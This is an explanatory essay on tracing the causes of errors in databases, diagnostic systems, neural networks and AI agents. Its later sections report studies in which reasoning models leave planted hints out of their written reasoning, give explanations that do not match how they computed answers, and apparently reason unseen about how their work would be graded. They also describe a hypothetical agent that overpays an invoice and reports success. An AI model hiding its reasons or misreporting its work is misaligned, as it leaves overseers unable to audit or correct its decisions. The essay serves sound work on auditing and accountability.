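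In the film example, the highest-ranked rows for Musical include *Sweeney Todd*, the one musical that Tim Burton directed, and three directors, Tim, David and Humphrey Burton. All four score 1/3. *Manon Lescaut*, one of several films by Humphrey Burton, scores only 1/5 because it becomes decisive only after two other directors and two of his other films are removed. From the ranking, the user can see that the query searched only for the surname and so also returned the work of two other directors.

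A row's responsibility score measures how much the result depends on that row, not how likely the row is to be wrong. In the loan case, *i* and *r* have the highest scores and are correct, while *a* and *b* have half that score and are both wrong. The score is a reasonable guide to what to check when nothing else is known, but better evidence should override it. Meliou and colleagues' software lets users mark rows as beyond suspicion and ranks only the rest. If the applicant's payslips confirm her income and the lender has checked its rule, only *a* and *b* remain.

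In *Why so? or Why no?*, Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2009) allow both rows and operations in the query to be causes, so a ranking could include the step that joined two tables as well as the data in them. Their approach also covers missing results. If an applicant does not appear on a list of approved loans, the possible causes are rows missing from the database that would have put her on it.

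How long these scores take to calculate depends on the query. For conjunctive queries, which only join tables and select rows, the 2010 paper proves that software can find all the causes quickly, often by running another database query. Ranking the causes is harder. If the query doesn't join a table with itself, the paper proves that the calculation is either fast or at least as hard as an NP-complete problem, and shows how to tell which. Ranking is hard in general for queries that do join a table with itself, as the lender's query requiring two matching entries did. *Query-Answer Causality in Databases* (2015) similarly reports that, for queries that combine several alternative conjunctive queries, finding the causes is fast but deciding whether a row's responsibility exceeds a given level is NP-complete.

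### Using results known to be right

In the circuit, the correct output was as informative as the wrong one, because it ruled out M2 as the only fault. *Tracing Data Errors with View-Conditioned Causality* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2011) applies the same idea to data. Its method looks for the smallest sets of inputs that someone could change to correct every wrong result without altering any right one.

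One example is a phone that infers from its sensors what its owner is doing. It concludes that the owner is driving if at least two of three conditions hold: the accelerometer detects little rhythmic movement, the signal from phone masts is changing quickly, and there is a GPS signal. It concludes that the owner is indoors if there is no GPS signal and the light is dim.

Suppose the accelerometer detects little rhythmic movement, the mast signal is steady, there is a GPS signal and the light is dim. The phone concludes that its owner is driving and is not indoors. It then recommends a petrol station, and the owner's response shows that at least the conclusion about driving was wrong.

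| What the phone learns | Smallest sets of wrong readings that would explain it |
|---|---|
| The owner is not driving | GPS alone, or accelerometer alone |
| The owner is not driving and is indoors | GPS alone |
| The owner is not driving and is outdoors | Accelerometer alone, or GPS and light together |

The first fact alone does not show which of two sensors caused the error. If the phone's other conclusion also turns out to be wrong, one faulty GPS reading explains both mistakes. If the other conclusion was right, the GPS reading can be wrong only if the light reading is wrong too, so the accelerometer is the more likely cause. The phone can then ignore the faulty sensor in its other inferences.

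Meliou and colleagues tested the method on real tracking data from mobile devices. Its average precision, which is 1 when every faulty input ranks above every correct one, stayed very close to 1. In some tests this was 60% better than looking only for single inputs whose correction would fix the results, and 75% better than ranking inputs by how strongly they generally affect the outputs. The software finds the causes by translating the problem into a logical formula and passing it to a standard solver, which took a few seconds even on the larger examples. The tests involved a modest number of sensors and conclusions, so they do not show how well the method would work on a large company's databases.

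A lender could use its other decisions in the same way. If it has applied *r* to thousands of people and later checks found the results correct, a fault in *r* is less likely. If it used the same income record to set the applicant's overdraft limit, and that limit was right, this is some evidence that *i* is correct, but not proof, because the limit might have been the same for an income of 1,900 or 2,100. De Kleer and Williams make the same point about circuits, where a faulty component may still give the right output for some inputs.

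The method also needs someone to establish which results are right. A phone gets this information when its owner follows or ignores a recommendation. The Post Office got very little of it because, when a subpostmaster denied a shortfall, it treated the denial as a sign of dishonesty instead of a report that Horizon's result might be wrong.

### A false source or a misreading

When a lender's program extracts facts from documents, a wrong entry in its database may mean that the document is wrong or that the program misread it. The entry looks the same either way, but the lender should ask the source for a correction if the document is wrong and repair its own software if the program misread it.

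Comparing several programs helps to distinguish a bad input from a faulty component. Suppose three programs each read register A's report on the applicant, and other registers list her payments independently.

| The three readings of register A | Other registers | More likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 700, 700, 700 | 500 | Register A is wrong |
| 700, 500, 500 | 500 | The first program misread the report |
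| 700, 700, 700 | 700 | The figure of 700 is correct |

One comparison proves little, since two programs might make the same mistake. Over many documents, however, a program turns out to be unreliable if it often disagrees with the others. A source also turns out to be unreliable if all the programs agree on what it says but other sources contradict it.

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), by Dong and colleagues at Google, was an early attempt to apply this idea across the web. They judged a page by whether its factual statements were correct, whereas search engines had mostly used outside signals such as links to the page. Programs extracted the statements automatically, and a statistical model jointly estimated how reliable each program was, what each page actually stated, and whether the statement was true. This kept a page from losing trust because a program had misread it.

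Like the circuit method, this approach works only if errors are independent. In the refused loan case, every source gave the same false figure of 700, so the approach would have made the lender more confident in it.

### Causes that act only together

The simplest way to look for a cause is to change one thing at a time and see whether the result changes. This fails for the loan because either register entry alone is enough to support the refusal. Someone who corrected *a* and *b* separately would conclude that neither mattered.

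Testing combinations of components solves this, but the number of tests grows quickly. A system with 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The problem is similar for an AI agent that takes 100 steps, but worse because changing one step can alter all the later ones.

*Program Actions as Actual Causes*, by Datta, Garg and colleagues, works through a case from computer security. Before sending a password to a server, a user checks the server's encryption key with three online notaries and accepts the key if at least two confirm it. An attacker supplies a false key, all three notaries wrongly confirm it, and the attacker gets the password.

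No single notary was decisive, because the other two would still have formed a majority. Each would have a responsibility of 1/2, but this number does not show which notaries acted together. Datta and colleagues instead look for sets of actions that together were enough to cause the breach. They find the shortest opening part of the log that can account for the breach, then set aside actions that only allowed another program to continue. For example, the user's program waits for three replies, so the third notary had to send something, but what it sent made no difference.

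Any of the three notaries could be the one whose reply made no difference, so the method returns three alternative causes, each with a different pair of notaries. Datta and colleagues think this matters for liability, because a court may want to hold a group responsible even though no member's action was enough on its own. The method also requires a log that preserves the order of messages between programs, since some breaches occur only if events happen in a particular order.

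### Errors that no component made

De Kleer and Williams state that, in troubleshooting, the engineer assumes the design is correct. Under that assumption, any difference between the predicted and measured output must come from a faulty part. If the designer had used a multiplier where the circuit needed an adder, and the multiplier worked, every measurement would match the prediction and the method would find no conflict.

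Robodebt had this kind of error. An engineer who compared the program's outputs with its specification would have found nothing wrong, because the specification required averaging. The film query is a milder example. Every row was correct and the database ran the query as typed, but the user had typed a surname when they meant one director.

The diagnosis of the loan included the rule *r* as a possible cause only because the lender had learned from outside the program that the refusal was wrong. A description of what the program ought to do reveals faults in a specification only if somebody writes it separately, for instance from the law or from checks on real cases. De Kleer and Williams also describe this reverse task, in which a scientist who trusts the observations treats every mismatch as a sign that the theory needs to change.

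Reiter's method has a related limit, since it requires a fixed list of the components that might fail. It cannot find an accidental connection between two wires, because that connection is not on the list. An unstated assumption in a program, such as Robodebt's assumption that earnings were steady, is just as easy to leave off the list.

### Causing an error and being to blame for it

Even a complete list of causes does not settle who should answer for an error. Datta and colleagues illustrate this with the film *Flight*, in which a pilot drinks and takes cocaine before flying a passenger plane. The plane goes into a dive because the maintenance staff failed to replace a worn part. Both the pilot and the maintenance staff broke the rules, but only the maintenance staff caused the dive. The pilot might lose his licence for his misconduct, while the maintenance staff could go to prison for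 manslaughter if people died.

In the password case, by contrast, the user followed every instruction but still helped cause the breach, which could not have happened unless the user had sent the password. To distinguish the user's role from the notaries', an investigator needs to know what each was supposed to do as well as what each did. Datta and colleagues treat causation as one part of accountability and leave blame as a separate question.

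The same distinction applies to the false cash deliveries at Dalmellington. Horizon would not have recorded the delivery four times if the subpostmistress had pressed the key only once. Her repeated key presses were a cause of the £24,000 shortfall, and so was the fault that let Horizon accept the same delivery more than once. Both would have a responsibility of 1. But people ordinarily press a key again when a screen does not clear, and accounting software should handle that. An investigator who had only a ranking of causes could easily have blamed her.

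## What can be recorded of a neural network's reasons?

The methods described so far work on computations made of separate steps that a person can name, such as a rule, a query or an adder. A neural network has no such steps. It turns its input into a long list of numbers, then multiplies, adds and adjusts them through many layers until it reaches an output. A large network multiplies by billions of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer runs the network on examples and repeatedly shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, so nobody chooses them individually.

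Suppose the lender replaces its rule with a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. The model receives the applicant's income record, the two register entries and the lending policy, and outputs a refusal. Even if the lender had room to store every multiplication that produced the refusal, an auditor could do little with them.

The refusal's provenance would include practically every weight, and the provenance of each weight would include much of the training data. This record would be accurate, but nearly the same for every decision the model makes. De Kleer and Williams's method of diagnosing circuits fails for a similar reason, because every wrong output would produce the same conflict set, containing all the weights. The method also needs a description of what each component should do, which nobody can give for an individual weight.

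The rule-based program stored the statement "payments are 35% of income", which an auditor could check and a clerk could withdraw. The network might instead have the number 0.82 at some position in its twelfth layer, which is neither true nor false. One such number often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't simply label it.

Researchers have developed partial substitutes for a record of a neural network's reasons. An engineer can run the model again, look for the training examples that shaped its output, trace a simplified path through its layers, or read the reasoning it generates before its answer.

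### Replaying a decision

Replay means rerunning a computation from its recorded inputs to inspect steps that nobody stored. To replay a language model's computation, the lender needs the model's weights, the complete input, the settings and the random seed.

The seed matters because these models produce text partly by chance. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The seed is the number from which the software generates its random choices, so the same seed gives the same choices. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same request should always produce the same text.

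In practice, running a model again on the same input often doesn't reproduce its output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which the company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City".

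The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

The order varies mainly because servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. The lender's result can therefore depend on how busy the server was. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and all the later text depends on that choice. Many engineers thought the order varied because the parts of a graphics processor finish their work at unpredictable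 times. Thinking Machines found that this was not the main cause, since a processor that repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time.

Storing the seed does not solve this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the random choices, while the arithmetic and the server need separate measures to make them repeatable. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that each request gets the same result whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman then matched. The rewritten operations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers in a separate test with a smaller model.

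Others have tried to reduce this slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request requiring a repeatable result could slow its whole batch by 56%. It proposes generating text the fast way, checking it, and redoing any part that differs from the repeatable version. *CoRun* (2026) mostly keeps the standard operations but schedules requests so that the batches always have the same shape. However, *Vosti* (2026) warns that even with repeatable arithmetic, results can differ if the server splits a long request differently or reuses stored results from an earlier one.

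*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact reproduction of large models as a tractable engineering problem. This seems right for a lender that runs a text model on its own machines, provided it also records the processor type and software version, since either can change the result. A lender that rents a model over the internet usually can't store the weights and must rely on the supplier to keep them. For models that generate images, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports no known evaluation of an equivalent remedy.

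Replay is most useful for testing a suspected input. The lender could change both register entries from 700 to 500 and run the model again. If the model then approves the loan, the payments mattered, though the test would not show which figure is true. Replay also requires repeatable results. In the Feynman test, about one answer in 125 differed from the rest at the 103rd token although the request was identical, so one changed answer proves little on a shared server.

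Replay can't isolate the effect of a bad training example, because that effect is already in the weights. The lender would have to train the model again without the example. Replay also can't identify a faulty internal mechanism on its own, but it regenerates the internal values that other methods need.

### Estimating the effect of a training example

Training data attribution means estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a model's output. The obvious test is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. For a large model, each retraining can cost millions of dollars, and there may be billions of examples to test.

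Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. If *z* is a training example, *t* is the case under investigation and *L* is the model's error, the formula is:

influence of *z* on *t* = −∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

- ∇*L*(*z*), the training gradient, lists how much the error on *z* would rise if each weight increased slightly. It shows in which direction *z* pulls the weights.
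- *H*, the Hessian, describes how these gradients change as the weights move, averaged over all the training data. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts a pull on the weights into the movement it would cause. A weight that the other examples hold firmly in place moves less than one they hardly constrain.
- ∇*L*(*t*), the test gradient, lists how much the error on *t* would rise if each weight increased slightly. The ᵀ means that the formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products.
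- The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient, to reduce the error.

If the influence is positive, giving *z* more weight in training would increase the error on *t*. Reversing the sign of the influence and dividing by the number of training examples gives an estimate of the effect of removing *z*.

Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, and predicts that every borrower will miss *w* payments. Its error for a borrower who misses *y* payments is ½(*w* − *y*)², so the gradient is *w* − *y* and the Hessian is 1. The lender trains the model on three borrowers who missed 2, 4 and 9 payments, and *w* settles at their average, 5. A new borrower misses 3 payments, so the error is ½(5 − 3)² = 2 and the test gradient is 5 − 3 = 2.

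| Payments missed by the training borrower | Training gradient | Influence | Estimated change in error after removal | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | −6 | +2.00 | +4.13 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 | +0.67 | +1.13 |
| 9 | −4 | +8 | −2.67 | −2.00 |

The formula correctly identifies the borrower who missed 9 payments as the one whose removal would help. But its estimates of the size of each effect are poor, and one is impossible, because an error of 2 cannot fall by 2.67. The estimates are poor because the formula describes the effect of a very small change in the data, and removing one of three borrowers is a large change. With thousands of borrowers, they would be much closer.

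The Hessian is a more serious problem for large networks because it has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, it would have 64 billion billion entries. Researchers have to use simplified versions, and the ranking of examples can depend on which one they choose. Some also rescale the scores so that sentences with very large gradients don't dominate the ranking.

The formula also assumes that the error has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which is not the case for neural networks. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence functions instead approximate the proximal Bregman response function. This is roughly how the finished model would change if the example counted for more or less, while the model's weights and other predictions stayed close to their current values. An auditor who wants to know what would have happened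 if the lender had never used the example therefore gets only a related quantity.

Recent tests on language models have had mixed results. *Under the Influence* (2026) examined whether influence functions find the right examples in the text used for pretraining, the main stage of a model's training. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but some lacked the property being studied. An example can rank highly because it has another feature that often accompanies that property. The results also varied with the property, the model's size and the version of the method.

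A stricter test is to change the training data and see whether the model changes as predicted. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing examples or changing their weight. It also discusses Infusion, a method that alters influential examples to change a model's behaviour, but worked reliably only for image models.

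Even a perfect estimate of each example's individual effect would miss some causes. As with the two register entries, either of two copies of a false sentence may be enough to cause an error, so removing only one changes nothing.

These uncertainties matter when money or blame depends on the result, for instance when authors want payment for the use of their work. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try different methods until one supports their claim.

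Influence functions can give an engineer a shortlist of suspect training examples, which should then be tested by retraining, perhaps on a smaller model. They are not designed to find a bad input or a faulty mechanism. For the refused loan, the errors were in the register entries, so an auditor using a ranking of training examples would be searching the wrong data.

### Searching the training data for the same words

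Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) consider influence functions intractable for training data with trillions of tokens. Their tool, OLMoTrace, instead searches for passages that appear word for word in both the model's answer and its training data. It works with the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all their training data. The largest of these models was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

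The tool is fast because the researchers sorted the data in advance. Their index lists every position in the training text, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find the longest match for a passage, the software looks up where the passage would fall in this order. The longest match must be next to that place, so one lookup is enough.

The software does this from every position in the answer and discards matches that lie inside longer ones. It then keeps the passages that are longest and contain the rarest words. The number of passages it keeps is at most 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, which is 23 passages for an answer of 458 tokens, the average in Liu and colleagues' test. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by relevance to the whole conversation. The search took about 4.5 seconds per answer.

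In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found the same words in the training data. Users can often open the original web page and judge whether it is reliable. In another example, the model solved a mathematics competition problem, and one step of its calculation appeared word for word in the data from a later stage of training.

Liu and colleagues warn against reading the documents as causes of the output or as evidence that it is true. The model might have produced the same sentence without having seen it, by combining facts it had learned elsewhere. The retrieved documents are also not always relevant. In an early version, an expert rated relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.90 for the top-ranked document and 1.43 for the top five.

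The search also misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the match into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

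If a model repeats a false sentence, OLMoTrace can find training documents that contain it, giving an engineer a good place to start looking for a bad training example. Investigating whether those documents caused the error requires influence functions or retraining. Most companies keep their training data private, so outsiders can't run such a search on their models.

### Tracing a path through the network

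In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a method that produces something closer to a justification record. An attribution graph is a diagram of the intermediate steps between one particular input and the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they build one:

1. They train a second network to imitate part of the original. It consists of "features", only a few of which are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has up to 30 million features.
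2. They run both networks on the input. Where the features fail to reproduce the original's values, they add "error nodes" to make up the difference. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves from one word to another.
3. They calculate the links. With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is simply a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph, so the software can work out how much each contributed.
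4. They remove the parts that hardly affect the output. This usually eliminates about 90% of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%. What remains can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so the researchers group similar features and label the groups by hand.
5. They test the graph on the original model. If the graph suggests that a group of features matters, they suppress those features and check whether the output changes as predicted.

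In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the Texas step, although the graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

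In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimated the total as roughly 92, and another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is how schools teach addition, and Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to give this explanation from its training text, separately from learning to add.

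The suppression tests mostly supported the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as though both numbers ended in 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91 rather than the 92 expected if both numbers ended in 6, so Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading too much into the exact numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what happened inside the model. One reason is that no links lead into an error node, so a trace that reaches one has to stop there. Another is that the method copies the attention patterns, so a graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it.

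The imitation may also reach the same answer as the original by different steps. In the first paper's tests on a small model, the imitation without corrections predicted the same next token as the original only 50% of the time. The corrections make the two outputs identical for the input being studied but do not guarantee that the steps are the same. An attribution graph, unlike a justification record, is therefore a hypothesis that researchers construct afterwards.

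Other groups can now build and check such graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for models whose weights are public. Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations.

Of the four substitutes, attribution graphs are the best suited to finding a faulty mechanism. This would be useful because a model can use the same features in different tasks. The features that add 6 and 9 were also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the correct year of publication was 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for adding 9 and 9, the model gave 1998. A fault in the original features could therefore cause both wrong sums and wrong dates, and an engineer looking only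 at the outputs would probably treat these as unrelated errors.

A graph can also show which inputs mattered. In a medical example, the model had to choose a question to ask a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain below the ribs, and it chose to ask about her vision. The graph showed that it had internally identified pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although nobody had mentioned it. Her pregnancy contributed most to this, followed by her blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead asked about her appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. A doctor who saw the graph would know to check the blood pressure reading first, but could not tell from the graph whether the reading was correct. A graph also does not identify the training examples from which the model learned about pre-eclampsia.

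### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. A lender could store this text cheaply, and an applicant could read it. For the refused loan, it might include payments of 700 and a ratio of 35%, much like the justification record.

A chain of thought is useful as a record only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes the process that produced the decision. The model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was not faithful, but the model gave that explanation after the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect the tokens that follow, though it may still leave out something that influenced the answer.

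Researchers usually can't check directly whether a model's account of its reasons is faithful, because they don't know the real reasons. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) describes an indirect test, based on work by Turpin and colleagues in 2023. The researchers give the model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account should mention the hint.

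In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran such a test with six kinds of hint: a user's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a visual pattern in the examples, an answer hidden in data attached to the question, leaked grading code, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

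Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Of the six hints, models acknowledged the supposed earlier answer least often, in 35.5% of cases.

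The percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's test, nearly twice the share that Chen and colleagues had found. Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether a piece of reasoning acknowledges the hint. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. It is therefore safer to conclude that omissions are common than to rely on any single figure.

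Young also found that words acknowledging a hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as the models suppressing the information, though a simpler explanation is that the answers are shorter. Either way, a lender that stores only the final answer would lose most of these mentions. Some companies now give customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, which could have a similar effect.

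*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might give some of its real reasons and leave out others, as people do when they summarise a decision. The paper also points out that a model may mention a hint only while checking its answer, without having relied on it. But an incomplete account can still mislead an investigator if it leaves out the input that was wrong.

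These problems also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that give the same answer to contradictory questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when the question is reversed, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better, but were still not entirely faithful.

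The evidence from 2026 is only partly reassuring. Anthropic says in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, that recent Claude models use planted hints too rarely for the test to be informative. However, researchers who repeated the test on 30 models, including ten Claude models, found that all of them still followed some incorrect hints. Reviewers of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 also point out that, in a small share of training runs, an analysis of the model's internal activity found unwritten reasoning about how its work would be graded.

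Written reasoning can still be the quickest way to find a bad input. If it shows payments of 700 listed in both registers, the applicant can see the mistake immediately, even if the reasoning is incomplete. It is much less reliable as evidence that a factor did not matter. If the applicant's postcode had made the model more likely to refuse her, the reasoning might still mention only her income and debts. The lender could check by replaying the decision with a different postcode. Written reasoning is also a poor guide to the model's internal mechanisms, as the addition example shows, and a model cannot reliably identify which training examples shaped its answer.

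## Can an AI agent's record show where it went wrong?

The language model that refused the loan read its input once and gave an answer. An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. At each step it can call a tool, such as a web browser or a payment system, read what the tool returns, and choose what to do next. The software that runs the agent usually stores a transcript of its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and tool results. People can read a transcript, unlike the multiplications inside the model, so an agent's errors should be easier to trace.

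### What a transcript contains and what it lacks

Suppose a clerk at a building firm asks an agent to settle an invoice from a supplier, Marsh Joinery.

| Step | In the transcript |
|---|---|
| 1 | The clerk's request: settle the Marsh Joinery invoice |
| 2 | The agent opens the invoice, which lists a total of 1,840, a deposit of 1,200 already paid, and a balance of 640 |
| 3 | The agent's note: Marsh Joinery is owed 1,840 |
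| 4 | The agent looks up Marsh Joinery's bank account |
| 5 | The agent looks up the firm's payment policy, which requires a manager's approval above 2,000 |
| 6 | The agent pays Marsh Joinery 1,840 |
| 7 | The agent reports to the clerk that it has settled the invoice |

The firm owed 640, so it overpaid by 1,200. The agent misread the invoice at step 3, but the payment went out at step 6. An accountant who examined only the payment would find the right bank account and an amount within the limit. To find the error, the accountant has to compare the note with the invoice, which is possible here because the software stored the invoice's text, not just a link to the file.

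Transcripts often don't include the reason an agent chose a tool. The agent could have drafted the payment and left the clerk to confirm it, and nothing in the table explains why it didn't. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, show why the reason is hard to work out afterwards, using the example of an agent that investigates a database failure by checking the listener, a program that accepts incoming connections. One agent might do this because it is checking every layer of the system in order, and another because it found the code "TNS" in an error message. Both would make the same tool call and get the same result. An agent's written reasoning may include the motive, but the tests with planted hints showed that it can also leave out something that influenced the model.

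The origin of a parameter, a value that the agent passes to a tool, can be just as unclear. The figure 1,840 appears in the invoice, the note and the payment. A reader will guess that the agent took it from the note, but the transcript, unlike a justification record, stores no link between the note and the payment.

Records also often leave out who was allowed to do what. The clerk wrote "settle", and the agent treated this as permission to send money. The transcript does not show whether the firm lets this clerk approve payments, or who gave the agent access to the bank account.

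### How often models find the faulty step

People can trace such errors by reading transcripts, but this is slow. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 transcripts of failed tasks, or nearly half an hour per transcript. The labelled transcripts form a benchmark called Who&When, which tests whether a language model can trace the errors instead.

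The transcripts come from 127 systems in which several agents divide the work of answering a question. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, and their transcripts have at most ten steps. The other transcripts have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a system that people designed by hand.

Each transcript has labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. In the Marsh Joinery case, steps 3 and 6 both qualify, because the agent could still have checked the invoice before paying. Under the benchmark's rule, step 3 would be the decisive one. The step where the trouble started is not always the best place for a repair. The firm might prevent more errors by adding a check before every payment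 than by improving how the agent reads invoices.

The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed these cases until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. A model's answer may therefore be reasonable even when it differs from the label.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using the model GPT-4o to find the error. They gave it the whole transcript at once, showed it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or had it repeatedly choose which half of the transcript contained the error. With the whole transcript, GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time on average, but found the right step only 8.7% of the time. Going one step at a time, it found the right step 14.2% of the time, compared with 11.6% for a random guess. No single method achieved both the 53.5% and the 14.2%, although the paper's summary attributes both to "the best method".

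*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on the same benchmark. The table gives the best score in each category, so the figures in a row can come from different methods or models.

| | Right agent, short transcripts | Right step, short transcripts | Right agent, long transcripts | Right step, long transcripts |
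|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 54.3% | 25.5% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| Newer models, October 2026 | 66.7% | 52.4% | 82.1% | 39.3% |

Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the agent at fault. GPT-5.6 Terra found more faulty steps than any other model in short transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.8 found the most in long ones.

The improvement is large, though the exact figures are uncertain. The 2026 percentages are all consistent with a test on only 63 short and 28 long transcripts, about half of the benchmark. If so, the best model found the wrong step in 11 of the 28 long transcripts (39.3%), and the runners-up in 10. The labels have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them. Even if the figures are right, an engineer who relied on the best model would look at the wrong step in about half of short transcripts and three-fifths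 of long ones.

A wrong answer can still be close enough to help. In the 2025 test, GPT-4o came within five steps of the labelled error in 43% of the long transcripts. All three methods also identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures, although they were often wrong about individual cases. That finding is enough to decide which agent to improve first, but not to explain a single error such as a wrong payment.

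Researchers have also trained small models for this task. *ASCon* (2026) reports finding the right agent 81.6% of the time and the right step 63.9% of the time, but on a different set of coding, mathematics and agent tasks, so the results are not comparable with those in the table. *StepFinder* (2026) reports more than three times the accuracy of the step-by-step method on Who&When's long transcripts. StepFinder gives priority to early steps, which suits a benchmark that labels the earliest decisive mistake but might mislead an engineer whose agent tends to fail late.

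Zheng and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple formula that uses the internal values of smaller models as they process each step of a transcript to score how likely that step is to be the faulty one. For one model with 7 billion weights, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of short transcripts, compared with 14.3% for the best way of prompting the model. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models contain information about the error that does not appear in their answers. However, the probe learned from labelled transcripts and the prompted model did not, so some of the probe's advantage may come from learning which kinds of step the experts tended to choose.

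### Recording the reasons while the agent works

Vispute and Kadam, of the software company Oracle, propose that the agent record its reasons as it makes each decision. In their Agent Execution Record, every step has separate fields for what the agent was trying to do, what it concluded from the tool's result, and how this affects its next move. For the invoice, the record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
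|---|---|
| Intent | Find out how much the firm owes Marsh Joinery |
| Tool result | Total 1,840, deposit paid 1,200, balance 640 |
| Observation | Marsh Joinery is owed 1,840 |
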